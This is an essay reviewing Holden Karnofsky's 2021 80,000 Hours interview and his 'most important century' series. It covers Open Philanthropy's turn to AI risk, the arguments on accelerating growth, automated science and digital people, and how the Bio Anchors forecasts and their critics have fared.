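# Holden Karnofsky's 2021 interview on "the most important century" and how its forecasts have held up

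## The interview, and why Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy turned to AI

"The most important century" is a series of essays that Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2021 for his blog, Cold Takes. He argues that the twenty-first century could be the most consequential in human history because people may build AI systems that take over scientific research. Those systems could bring about, within decades, a future that most of us would expect to be thousands of years away. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation with billions of dollars to give away, and it was already basing a good part of its decisions on this idea.

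Karnofsky discussed the series on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Episode 109, Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* (2021), came out on 19 August 2021, with Rob Wiblin as host and Keiran Harris as producer. It runs for more than two hours and covers only the first half of the conversation. The essays were still appearing. Wiblin had read them in preview, and Karnofsky was still working on the last part, about what anyone should do. Wiblin told listeners at the outset that Open Philanthropy was one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders, and that he found the common-sense case for this sort of work as strong as anybody's. The interview is friendly, and Karnofsky raises most of the objections himself.

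His background was in a very different kind of charity. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with solid evidence behind them, such as those that distribute malaria nets, and recommends them to ordinary donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna later came to them with a far larger fortune to give away, and Open Philanthropy grew out of that work. By the summer of 2021 it had recommended more than $1 billion in grants. Shortly before the interview, it promoted Alexander Berger to co-chief executive in charge of global health and wellbeing, while Karnofsky kept the longtermist grants.

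Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so a longtermist grantmaker judges a grant by how much it improves the prospects of the whole future, whereas Berger's team would count the years of healthy life gained. *AI Timelines*, one of the essays in Karnofsky's series, defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring us into "a new, qualitatively different future".

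### From sceptic to advocate

Karnofsky heard about all this years before he acted on it. He told 80,000 Hours that he was meeting people who worried about advanced AI within about a month of leaving his job to start GiveWell, and that he went to the Singularity Summit, a conference on the subject, a year later. Open Philanthropy didn't begin to say that it wanted to spend money on the problem until 2015 or 2016. He decided to work on it full-time only in the year or so before the interview.

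Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016) is the longest record of what happened in between. The people he met in 2007 pointed him to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argued that a very powerful AI need not share human values and that getting it to do so was a hard, neglected problem. Karnofsky found the argument fascinating and could see its logic, but he held back because hardly anyone with relevant-looking credentials endorsed it. He assumed that an important topic would have experts, and that they must have strong counterarguments but were not bothering to reply.

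In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI that included his guess at the missing counterargument. MIRI seemed to him to assume that future AI systems would be "agents", which pursue goals by acting in the world, when they might just as easily be "tools", which only work out answers for a person to use. His friends in technical jobs tended to find the tool idea natural, which encouraged him.

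After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky began to meet people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks of AI or wary of looking unserious, and had no particular reason for dismissing them. He was more surprised by the reception of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out much the same worries. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it was widely praised, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values with ours was a problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the tool argument. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the matter for him. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he concluded that no academic field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise"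 on these risks, and said that his own change from sceptic to advocate had been a major factor in the foundation's decision to take them up.

He told Wiblin that building AI systems is not the same as studying when very advanced ones will arrive, just as an engineer who works on clean energy is not necessarily the person to ask about climate projections.

The *Superintelligence* episode gave Karnofsky a decent reason to change his mind, since he had a clear expectation and it failed. Much of his other evidence consisted of impressions from friends and their colleagues in one city. The discovery also only removed a reason for doubt. A claim that no expert has examined can still be false, so he needed separate evidence that it was true.

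That positive case had also changed shape by 2021. Inside Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours, he distinguished "track one" and "track two" arguments. Track two starts from philosophy. The future could hold so many people that even a tiny chance of saving it outweighs everything else, so one looks for whatever could affect it and lands on AI. Track one starts from the world: a huge event may well be coming this century, and people who want to help should pay attention to it, even if they value the far future quite modestly. His example of a modest value was to treat preventing an AI catastrophe as 100 times as good as saving everyone alive today. (Modest is relative here. Anyone who gives no weight to people not yet born would reject that figure too.)

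Karnofsky never cared much for track two. At one time, most of the MIRI supporters he met told him that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it the best charity. He rejected this reasoning, which philosophers know as "Pascal's mugging". In that thought experiment, a stranger promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet, and if the reward is big enough, by a naive calculation you should hand it over however unlikely the story. He noted in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that MIRI itself also opposed such arguments.

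Track one needs a real probability, so preferring it means relying on a forecast that could be wrong. Karnofsky accepted this. He said that if better projections had shown that computing power would stop getting cheaper within ten years, he would have been left with the philosophical case, which he found "less compelling, but still somewhat compelling", and would have had much less energy for the whole thing. Neither track establishes whether anything one can do will help, and he told Wiblin that the "so what" was still underdeveloped.

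Karnofsky himself brought up another cause, his change of role, which had little to do with evidence. His job at GiveWell was to give strangers advice they could check, which left no place for speculative bets on AI. At Open Philanthropy, taking risks on unusual ideas was closer to being part of his job.

### The worldview investigations

By the late 2010s Open Philanthropy was making large decisions based on ideas that existed mainly in conversations, on whiteboards and in shared Google Docs. Karnofsky thought this was unhealthy. When he and his colleagues presented the ideas to economists or AI researchers, they could not state them clearly enough for anyone to refute. So the foundation set up a team to write them out in enough detail for sceptics to challenge. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, dates the start of this "worldview investigations" work to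 around the beginning of 2019 and recalls an early summary of the hypotheses: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

The table lists the five reports Karnofsky named in the interview, plus one on past predictions that he used alongside them. The short titles are his, and the last column is based on what he wrote about who had checked each report.

| Report | Question | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
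| *Brain Computation* (Joe Carlsmith) | How much computation would it take to match a human brain? | Over 20 conversations with experts, no published reviews |
| *Bio Anchors* (Ajeya Cotra) | When will someone be able to afford to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do? | Machine learning researchers |
| *Semi-informative Priors* (Tom Davidson) | What would you forecast if you knew only how long and how hard people had tried, and that they had not yet succeeded? | Academics working on probability and uncertainty |
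| *Explosive Growth* (Tom Davidson) | Could the world economy grow by more than 30% a year before 2100? | Economists |
| *Human Trajectory* (David Roodman) | Where does economic history lead if you extend its curve? | None |
| *Past AI Forecasts* (Luke Muehlhauser) | Has AI been over-hyped so often that we should mark down today's forecasts? | None |

Together they led Karnofsky to think that transformative AI was more likely than not this century. But they are long and technical, and no single document showed how they fitted together. He said that gap was "driving me crazy", and he wrote much of the series on his own time to fill it.

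### Acting without a field of experts

Karnofsky described the sceptical objection he took most seriously roughly as follows. The claim is wild, and it flatters the people who make it. Outsiders cannot judge the arguments, and the group discussing them is small, homogeneous and insular. It all looks like a story that clever people tell themselves and illustrate with charts. The sceptic would therefore reconsider only when there is a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts who have criticised each other's work and reached the kind of agreement that climate scientists have.

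He agreed with most of this, including the point about insularity, and told Wiblin that the subject had no field like climatology, just "a few people writing reports". But he disputed the conclusion and gave three reasons.

The most obvious argument against waiting for experts is that a field takes decades to form, and if transformative AI comes on like a slow-motion pandemic, every extra year of preparation counts. Extra time would help in that case, but the argument assumes part of its conclusion. Waiting does harm only if transformative AI is reasonably likely to come soon, and the sceptic doubts that this group can judge whether it is. Karnofsky's comparisons are also a little awkward, because epidemiology existed before COVID-19, and for the climate he had to ask readers to imagine emissions rising with no climate science. In the interview, he granted that waiting for experts had not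 made it too late to act on climate change, only that latecomers had missed some of the best opportunities.

Another of his reasons is that publicity is the best way to find out if the idea is wrong. He cited "Cunningham's Law", the internet joke that the fastest way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. Open Philanthropy published the reports and commissioned outside reviews. Some reviews disagreed on significant points, but in Karnofsky's judgement none showed a report contradicting a clear consensus. That is a low bar, because by his own account the subject has no consensus. The foundation also arranged the reviews itself, and two of the six reports in the table had none. Reviewers who were experts on one part of the argument could hardly vouch for all of it.

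Klein's *Transcript* (2021), an interview for The New York Times, took the thesis to a general audience. But listeners can't be expected to check the argument as referees would, and *Bio Anchors* alone is over 150 pages long.

However, a foundation that pays for work on a hypothesis attracts people who believe it, an effect Karnofsky seems not to have considered. He said in the interview that it was hard for someone who did not share his view to become a grantee he was excited to fund. In the acknowledgements to Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he traced a huge amount of his thinking to Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. His wife, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, was among the readers of the earliest drafts. Agreement within such a close circle counts for less than the same agreement among strangers would, though that does not make the arguments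 wrong. His best outside check was a survey of AI researchers. The dates they gave were close to his, but he doubted that they had thought hard about the question.

His remaining reason is, to my mind's eye of the dispute, the hardest to dismiss: 

a rule of ignoring everything that lacks expert consensus guarantees that you will never be early to anything. GiveWell's critics used to tell him that if he demanded randomised trials for every charity he would miss some of the best ones, and he came to think they had a point. Better to run some risk of self-delusion, he wrote, than to fail when it counts most. The trouble is that a believer in any fringe theory could say the same. Karnofsky half conceded this to Wiblin when he remarked that people who turn away weird ideas, cults included, often do very well out of it.

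The reply is a good argument for investigating the hypothesis, and for a large foundation to bet part of its money on it while Berger's side continues its work on malaria and other problems. It is a weaker reason for an individual to rearrange a career, and Karnofsky told Wiblin that waiting for expert agreement was not crazy, though he disagreed with it.

### Grants, and Karnofsky's later career

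Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the main bottleneck was people rather than money, because too few saw the world in a way that would lead them to start the projects he wanted to fund. Open Philanthropy was giving tens of millions of dollars a year to longtermist causes and had a lot more available, but he thought that even finding every good person already in the area would not double that total. He therefore expected most of the foundation's near-term growth to come on Berger's side, and wanted the longtermist team to stay small and experimental and to create opportunities itself. For example, the episode ended with a notice that Open Philanthropy was recruiting for a fellowship that would train people in technology policy, especially AI, and help place them in Washington. The essays served the same purpose, since a reader who came to share Karnofsky's view might one day become a grantee.

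He kept discussing the thesis in interviews, including Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, recorded while he was still co-chief executive, and Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025). Between those two interviews he moved from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to the AI company Anthropic. He left the foundation in April 2024, according to its editor's note on his *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI*, reported that he was a member of technical staff working on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models. Carlsmith, who had come to lead the worldview investigations team, followed him to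 Anthropic in November 2025.

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, after Open Philanthropy granted the company $30 million. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has disclosed a financial interest in both companies through her. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, still lists her as president.

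## The argument: growth, automated science, digital people and lock-in

When Wiblin asked for a recap, Karnofsky summarized the series in three claims. Humanity could eventually build a digital civilization that spans the galaxy and stays stable for a very long time. This could happen much sooner than most of us imagine if growth accelerates, which it might once people can copy or automate the human work that drives the economy. And AI could provide that automation this century. In that case, he told 80,000 Hours, 100,000 years of progress "could become 10 years, could become 1 year".

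He gives the first claim the least support. In *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition of his Cold Takes essays, he estimates that a ship no faster than those we already have could reach the edge of the galaxy in about 1.4 billion years. The universe is nearly ten times as old as that, and no other civilization seems to have made the trip. He thinks it more likely than not that we never will either, because settling other planets may be practically impossible, nobody may want to, or we may destroy ourselves first. He objects only to people who are sure it will never happen.

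Karnofsky adds that even someone who expects it to take 100,000 years should find our position strange, because that date and his own fall in the same pixel on a timeline of the galaxy. That is true, but a pixel that wide covers a thousand centuries, so the point shows at most that we live in a remarkable era. The case for this particular century depends on how quickly it happens.

### Growth and its limits

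Karnofsky adapted his best-known calculation from Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size (1.02^8200). The Milky Way contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

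Karnofsky grants that we can imagine an economy growing without more matter, since value doesn't weigh anything, but he thinks a civilization that packed so much value into an atom would have to be radically unlike ours. He also cites a similar calculation for energy, which gives a tighter limit. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, we would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

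So today's growth must end within 82 centuries. It could fade out, collapse in a catastrophe, or speed up first and then hit the limits. We can't tell from the arithmetic which of these will happen or how soon.

At a steady 2% a year, the economy would be only about 4.8 times as big in 2100 as it was in 2021 (1.02^79). In the interview, Karnofsky guessed four times and Wiblin calculated seven, which is the result for a full hundred years. Karnofsky called an increase of this size "not that crazy", and he wanted to distinguish his view from the popular idea that ordinary exponential growth is already carrying us to infinity. His argument needs accelerating growth, in which the yearly rate itself rises.

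### The feedback loop

In Karnofsky's account, the growth rate rose for most of history. People had ideas, such as better ways to grow corn, that raised output. The extra output fed more people, who had more ideas. But people find the easy ideas first, so growth accelerates only if the number of people looking for ideas rises faster than the difficulty of finding them.

Such a loop behaves very differently from compound interest. Take a simple case in which every doubling of the economy also doubles its growth rate. If the first doubling takes 35 years, the second takes 17.5, the third 8.75, and so on:

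35 + 17.5 + 8.75 + 4.375 + … = 70 years

The economy would double infinitely many times in 70 years, compared with twice under steady growth. If it starts at size 1, its size after *t* years is 70 / (70 − *t*). That gives 2 after 35 years, 4 after 52.5 years, and no finite value at 70 years. The tenth doubling would take about 25 days. A real economy would reach some physical limit before year 70, and Karnofsky takes "infinite" growth to mean the fastest growth possible until that limit.

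The loop broke in the last two centuries. As people grew richer, they began to have fewer children (the demographic transition), so new ideas produced richer people instead of more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this to explain both the acceleration of growth over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the last 150. Anything that let the effective population grow with output again could restore the loop. Karnofsky illustrates this with the Duplicator, a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies whoever walks in.

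Karnofsky had asked his colleague David Roodman to extend the curve of economic history without thinking about AI. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) found that steady exponential growth fits the record of world output over many millennia badly, and that the curve that fits better reaches infinity this century. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky puts that date between 2043 and 2065. A reader commenting on the forum copy of Roodman's paper summed up the result as a 50% chance of an explosion before 2047.

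I don't put much weight on those dates, and neither does Karnofsky, who accepts that economists still dispute whether the curve fits the data. A bigger problem is that the curve got its shape from a feedback loop that has since stopped. Anyone who extends the curve is assuming that something will restart the loop, which is the point in question.

Karnofsky uses the result more modestly, to answer people who say the world economy doesn't change that fast. The answer works because growth of a few percent a year is itself recent and very abnormal. Davidson was about as cautious. He found both explosive growth (more than 30% a year) and stagnation plausible, and gave AI-driven explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10%.

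### PASTA and the bottlenecks

Karnofsky's candidate for a real Duplicator is PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), which is AI that can do essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. It may be one system or many. He prefers the term to "artificial general intelligence" because AI that could do research and little else would be enough for his argument.

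Karnofsky starts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. After each game, training slightly adjusted the connections in its neural network, until it could tell which side was likely to win. In principle, an AI could learn a game called "cause scientific and technological advancement" in the same way. Its moves would include designing an experiment, and a panel of people would score them. Karnofsky calls this version wildly impractical. He expected developers to train separate systems to write papers, check them for errors, design manufacturing processes and manage other systems, until together they covered everything.

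The loop depends on how much automated scientists cost to run. Training a system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever can afford to train one automated scientist can afford to run a great many copies. Those copies can work on making the next ones better and cheaper. Karnofsky told Wiblin that none of this would follow if running a single automated worker for a year cost as much as the entire world economy.

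That much seems right to me. But he gets from there to 100,000 years of progress in ten by intuition, without a calculation. Some experiments take a year no matter how many scientists there are. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, Karnofsky (2021) picked the question of how complete the automation has to be as the weakest point in the series.

Economists have objected most strongly to the same point. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI does 95 of them instantly. The project now takes five hours, and no further improvement to the AI will make it any faster. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes a paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, who wrote that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" and applied this to producing ideas as well as goods.

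Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has since developed the point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He compares production to a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest link, and concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. His favourite evidence, which Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes, is that desktop computers have roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Their users' productivity has not risen in proportion, and American growth has stayed at about 2%.

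Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, split key sectors of the US economy into tasks and found that, within a task, the productivity of machines has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation speeds growth by moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines, but the tasks left to people then limit overall growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites two forecasts from Jones and Tonetti's paper: output 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100.

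Jones and Tonetti do get an explosion. According to the summary by Princeton BCF (2026), a finance centre at Princeton University, it is delayed by 75 years, until just after the end of the century. Their disagreement with Karnofsky is therefore mostly about how soon machines will take over the last human tasks. The paper is also a draft that carries the warning "the numbers may change", and history is an unreliable guide to a technology that might replace researchers altogether, which computers in the 1970s could not do.

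Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the opposite prediction, that weak links will still limit growth after 2030, but that they will mostly be things like energy and no longer human labour. That would also be a problem for Karnofsky's argument, because automated scientists still need chips and power stations, and he treats their lack of a human body as a minor handicap.

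The weak-links objection succeeds against anyone who expects explosive growth from AI that does most, but not all, of the work. It doesn't refute the claim about PASTA, which by definition leaves no human link in research, though physical links remain. Other studies haven't settled the question. Discover's *AI will drive explosive growth in the global economy* reports on a review that concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

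### Digital people

Karnofsky admits he has no idea what science would produce if it sped up that much, and he picks one technology, digital people, as an example. A digital person is a computer simulation of a person, detailed enough to act as that person would. Karnofsky asks readers to think of the football player Jerry Rice, who looked a little more lifelike in each year's edition of a video game, and to imagine the improvements continuing until the simulated Rice jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes.

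Three properties that we take for granted in software would make such people revolutionary:

- **Speed.** They could run much faster than we do, or slower to save money.
- **Copying.** An employer could take the best person for a job and make a thousand copies, each starting from the moment she came back rested from a holiday. A social scientist could compare two copies of the same man, one of whom had meditated for three years.
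- **Control of the environment.** Whoever writes the virtual world decides what the people in it experience. They need never be ill or hungry, but an owner could also torture them.

Digital people could also live anywhere with metal, energy and a way to cool computers, which would make settling the galaxy much easier.

Nobody knows how to make a digital person. Karnofsky thinks computers may already be powerful enough and that the hard part is neuroscience, which is nowhere near describing what a brain does in enough detail. He expects digital people this century only if something like PASTA comes first and does the neuroscience.

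Karnofsky believes digital people would be conscious, and borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers to support this. If someone replaced one neuron in your brain with a device that takes in and sends out exactly the same signals, you would behave as before and could not notice a difference. If they then replaced the other neurons one by one, your brain would end up as a computer. You would never have noticed your experience fading, because noticing would have changed what you said. Karnofsky adds that a digital copy of him would insist that it was conscious for the same reasons he does.

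Karnofsky's argument shows that a digital copy of a person would say and believe the same things as the original. To conclude that it would also feel the same, you have to assume that consciousness causes us to say we are conscious, and that it depends on how the brain processes information rather than what the brain is made of. Karnofsky states these assumptions openly, and they are reasonable, but a philosopher who thinks biology matters to consciousness would reject them. The copy's testimony can't settle the question, because an unconscious simulation would say the same things.

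Karnofsky's better reply is that most of his argument holds even if digital people would not be conscious. They would be just as productive and could still take over the galaxy, but less would be at stake because their own lives would not matter.

### Lock-in

Karnofsky thinks digital people could remove most of the causes that have kept dictators from holding power forever, such as death, a new generation that wants something else, droughts and invasions. Digital people would not have to age, and their environment would not have to run out of anything. Their rulers could also write stability into the software. In his example, a president sends a virtual society to another star with himself in charge, and whenever his digital copy loses an election, the program resets to an earlier state. Rebels outside the simulation could still destroy the server, but the nearest ones might be light-years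 away.

The same method could protect human rights permanently. Karnofsky complained to Wiblin that readers kept assuming he was either enthusiastic about this future or predicting disaster, when his view was that "it could be either". A world of digital people could end disease and poverty or make tyranny permanent, and the outcome might depend on how people set it up at the start.

Critics doubted that lock-in would be permanent. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky concedes that his original treatment was "pretty hand-wavy" and takes up an objection from Overcoming Bias. The objection is that a government that controls everything inside its borders still has rivals outside them, and if societies keep fighting or threatening each other, none can safely stay the same.

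He answers that the first country to develop PASTA might gain the equivalent of centuries of technology within months and have no rivals left. Alternatively, the great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or space settlements might turn out to be easier to defend than to attack. These are all possible, but he has no evidence that any is likely, so I think the objection still holds against lock-in as a forecast.

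He argues more convincingly that a free society has to keep resisting the temptation to lock itself in, but may never be able to reverse the decision if it gives in once. Over a long enough time, this makes lock-in more likely wherever it is technically possible and outsiders don't interfere.

Karnofsky then tries to make his thesis depend less on this dispute. He argues that continued competition may also lead to a predictable outcome, a galaxy filled with beings that do little except work and fight for resources. And if people deliberately keep the future open, he says, that decision would be the most important event in history. This is a bit too convenient, since every kind of future now counts in favour of the thesis. The thesis still requires the choice between these futures to fall in this century, which depends on the timing of AI.

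### Is this century too special to believe in?

The objection that held Karnofsky back longest is that there are a great many centuries and only one can be the most important. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued along these lines in an essay on whether we live at the "hinge of history". If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total. If civilization lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky says it might, there are tens of millions, and a randomly chosen century has less than one chance in 10 million of being the most important.

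Karnofsky replies that ours is not a random century, because if a galactic civilization is coming at all, its launch must fall early in civilization's history, which is where we are. If the launch will happen some time in the next 100,000 years, any given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it. He puts the chance for this century at 15 to 30%, and admits that other evidence has to account for the roughly hundredfold difference. By Bayes' rule, that evidence would have to be about 180 to 430 times as likely if the launch happens this century as if it does not.

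Karnofsky replies by pointing to the speed of economic growth, the burst of science since 1500 and the youth of AI research. The last is the most useful, because when people have worked on a problem for only a few decades, a few more can add a large share of all the effort ever made. Past failure is then weak evidence that they will keep failing. Fast growth supports his case only to the extent that it makes transformative AI more likely, since a century can be unusual in many ways unrelated to AI. The reply defeats the one-in-10-million version of the objection, but it leaves his conclusion far from established, and most of the remaining support has to come from forecasts of AI itself.

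A related complaint is that Karnofsky never defines importance. He names two things that would qualify a century: the moment when humans stop being the main force in world events, and the start of a stable civilization across the galaxy. But he gives no scale for comparing this century with, say, the one in which farming began. This seems a fair criticism of the title. He has said that he cares more about drawing attention to neglected problems than about whether the title is literally true, and the two descriptions are clear enough for that purpose.

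Finally, we might be living in a simulation. A future civilization that could run digital people might well want to rerun the century in which it began, so there could be many simulated copies of that century for each original. Karnofsky takes this idea more seriously than most people do, and told 80,000 Hours that he had trouble believing in the most important century until someone would discuss it with him. He and his colleagues concluded that the idea changes some of the numbers but not what anyone should do.

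I find that only half convincing. People in a simulation can still suffer from badly handled AI, so we have reason to prevent it whether or not we live in one. But the galaxy that simulated people hope to settle may not exist, in which case most of the stakes disappear. Relying on the sheer size of those stakes anyway would be the "track two" reasoning that Karnofsky wanted to do without.

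## When transformative AI would come: the 2021 forecast and its critics

In his essays, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The table compares these figures with the estimates he drew on, as he reported them in *AI Timelines*.

| Estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's forecast | more than 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |
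| Survey of AI researchers (2017) | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| *Bio Anchors* (Cotra) | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| *Semi-informative Priors* (Davidson) | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The survey's result matches Karnofsky's forecast almost exactly, but it is weaker support than it seems because the researchers' answers were inconsistent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers and asked most of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was about 2061. They asked the rest when all occupations would be fully automatable, which should follow soon afterwards, and the median answer was about 2138. Their figure for the automation of AI research, which is itself a task that human workers do, was about 2104. Karnofsky called the survey "potentially not very informative" in *Are we "trending toward" transformative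 AI?* because of these contradictions.

Davidson's numbers are low because he deliberately ignored nearly everything about how AI works. The classic starting point for this kind of estimate is Laplace's rule, under which the chance of success after *n* failed attempts is 1/(*n* + 2) on the next try. If every year since the field began in 1956 counts as a failed attempt, the rule gives about a 19% chance of success in the 15 years to 2036. Davidson thought the rule gave ambitious projects far too high a chance of success in their first years, so he started lower, then allowed for the rapid growth in researchers and computing power. Karnofsky used the result only to settle the burden of proof, arguing that even someone who knows nothing about the technology shouldn't be too surprised if transformative AI comes soon.

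That leaves *Bio Anchors*, which he told 80,000 Hours was "doing most of the work" behind his specific dates.

### How Bio Anchors arrives at a date

Ajeya Cotra began by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knows this number, so she made several guesses based on biology and gave each a weight. Most of them assume a model that does about as much computation as a human brain. The computation needed to train it then depends on how long it has to work before anyone can tell whether it did well. An attempt that can be judged only after a day takes 86,400 times as much computation as one that can be judged after a second. Cotra considered periods from seconds to years, and her highest guess was all the computation that animal brains have done throughout evolution.

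Next she estimated how much computation a developer could afford in each future year. Computation gets cheaper, companies become willing to spend more on it, and researchers find algorithms that need less of it for the same result. Multiplying the growth from these three trends gives the growth in effective compute, which Open Philanthropy defines as physical compute times the quality of the software. For example, one operation with 2025 software might accomplish as much as ten with 2020 software.

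The last step is to find, for each guess about the requirement, the first year in which someone can afford it. The probability of transformative AI by 2036, for example, is the combined weight of all the guesses that have become affordable by then.

The best AI model of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10^23 operations to train, and a typical estimate of the requirement for transformative AI was about a trillion (10^12) times higher. If effective compute grows *g*-fold every year, closing that gap takes 12 / log₁₀(*g*) years, or about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold growth.

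In the interview, Karnofsky gave a simplified version of the argument. He said that nobody had yet trained a model with even 1% of the computing power of a human brain, but that on Cotra's projections people would be able to afford far more than a brain-sized model this century, and perhaps even the evolution-sized computation towards the end of it. Many of the numbers could therefore be wrong and the forecast would still put transformative AI before 2100.

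Karnofsky said the projections of computing power were the part of the forecast that "most needs improvement", because they extended a curve and nobody had worked out how long chips could keep getting better or what might replace them. He hoped someone would work this out within a year or two, and expected the results to look similar. He also said that computation might not be the bottleneck. AI might need fundamentally different algorithms that a few decades of well-funded research would not produce, or people might be unable to build a training environment for some human tasks. He said his view would change a lot if a study showed that honeybees easily do something that large AI models are nowhere near doing.

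All of these doubts are reasons to expect transformative AI later than forecast. But correcting the biggest error that people have since found in the growth rates makes the forecast date earlier.

### The sceptics who expected it later

In 2022 a forecasting tournament on existential risks brought together AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Karnofsky admitted that he had no relevant track record, so superforecasters are a natural group to defer to if you distrust a small circle of believers. The superforecasters were much less impressed by AI than Open Philanthropy's staff were.

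One of the questions we can now check, covered in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, was how much would be spent on computation for the largest AI experiment. The superforecasters expected $35 million by 2024, $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050. Cotra had expected $1 billion in 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million on training GPT-4.5, which it released that year. Cotra's forecast was about 2.5 times that estimate, while spending passed the superforecasters' 2050 figure about 25 years early. This is a good reason not to defer to the superforecasters on transformative AI, though it doesn't prove them wrong about it.

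Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made a more structured argument in 2023. In their account, AI can transform the economy by 2043 only if researchers find the algorithms, running the AI becomes as cheap as hiring a person, factories make good robots and enough chips, and no war, pandemic or regulation gets in the way. They estimated the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied them to get 0.4%. The point is serious because a story can sound likely at every step and still be very unlikely as a whole; ten steps at 58% each multiply to about 0.4%.

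Karnofsky had rejected this way of looking at it two years earlier. He told 80,000 Hours that his view was not "a super conjunctive hypothesis" and that nobody had to believe ten independent things to hold it. Every number in the forecast could be too high or too low, so errors might cancel, and something close to what he described might happen even if his exact scenario did not. He made an exception for PASTA, saying that without it this would be far less likely to be the most important century. He accepted that reasonable people could choose lower probabilities than his, but had trouble seeing how anyone could get below about 10%.

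The disagreement is about how much the early steps help with the later ones. AI that can do research could also design better robots and chip factories, so it should make the remaining steps much more likely. If each of the ten steps has an 80% chance, the product is 11%, and at 90% it is 35%. The result is so sensitive to modest changes in the ten guesses that multiplying them adds little. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also chose a harder target than Karnofsky's, since PASTA doesn't require cheap robots for every kind of manual work.

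### Yudkowsky's attack from the other side

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early warnings about AI had first drawn Karnofsky's attention, published a long attack on *Bio Anchors*. He thought its dates were too late, but his main complaint was that the method couldn't produce a meaningful date at all. He argued that brains and computers work so differently that you can't infer how much computation one needs from how much the other needs. In his view, averaging guesses that have no basis in reality doesn't give them one, even if the calculations are detailed.

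He expected AI sooner because he thought the current approach would either succeed faster than Cotra predicted or, if it would take until the 2050s, people looking for a better one would probably find it before then.

The method has a mixed record, and its estimates have varied too widely to narrow down the date much. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used brain comparisons in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, then moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used a similar approach to predict the late 2020s, which now looks much better than the forecast Cotra made twenty years later.

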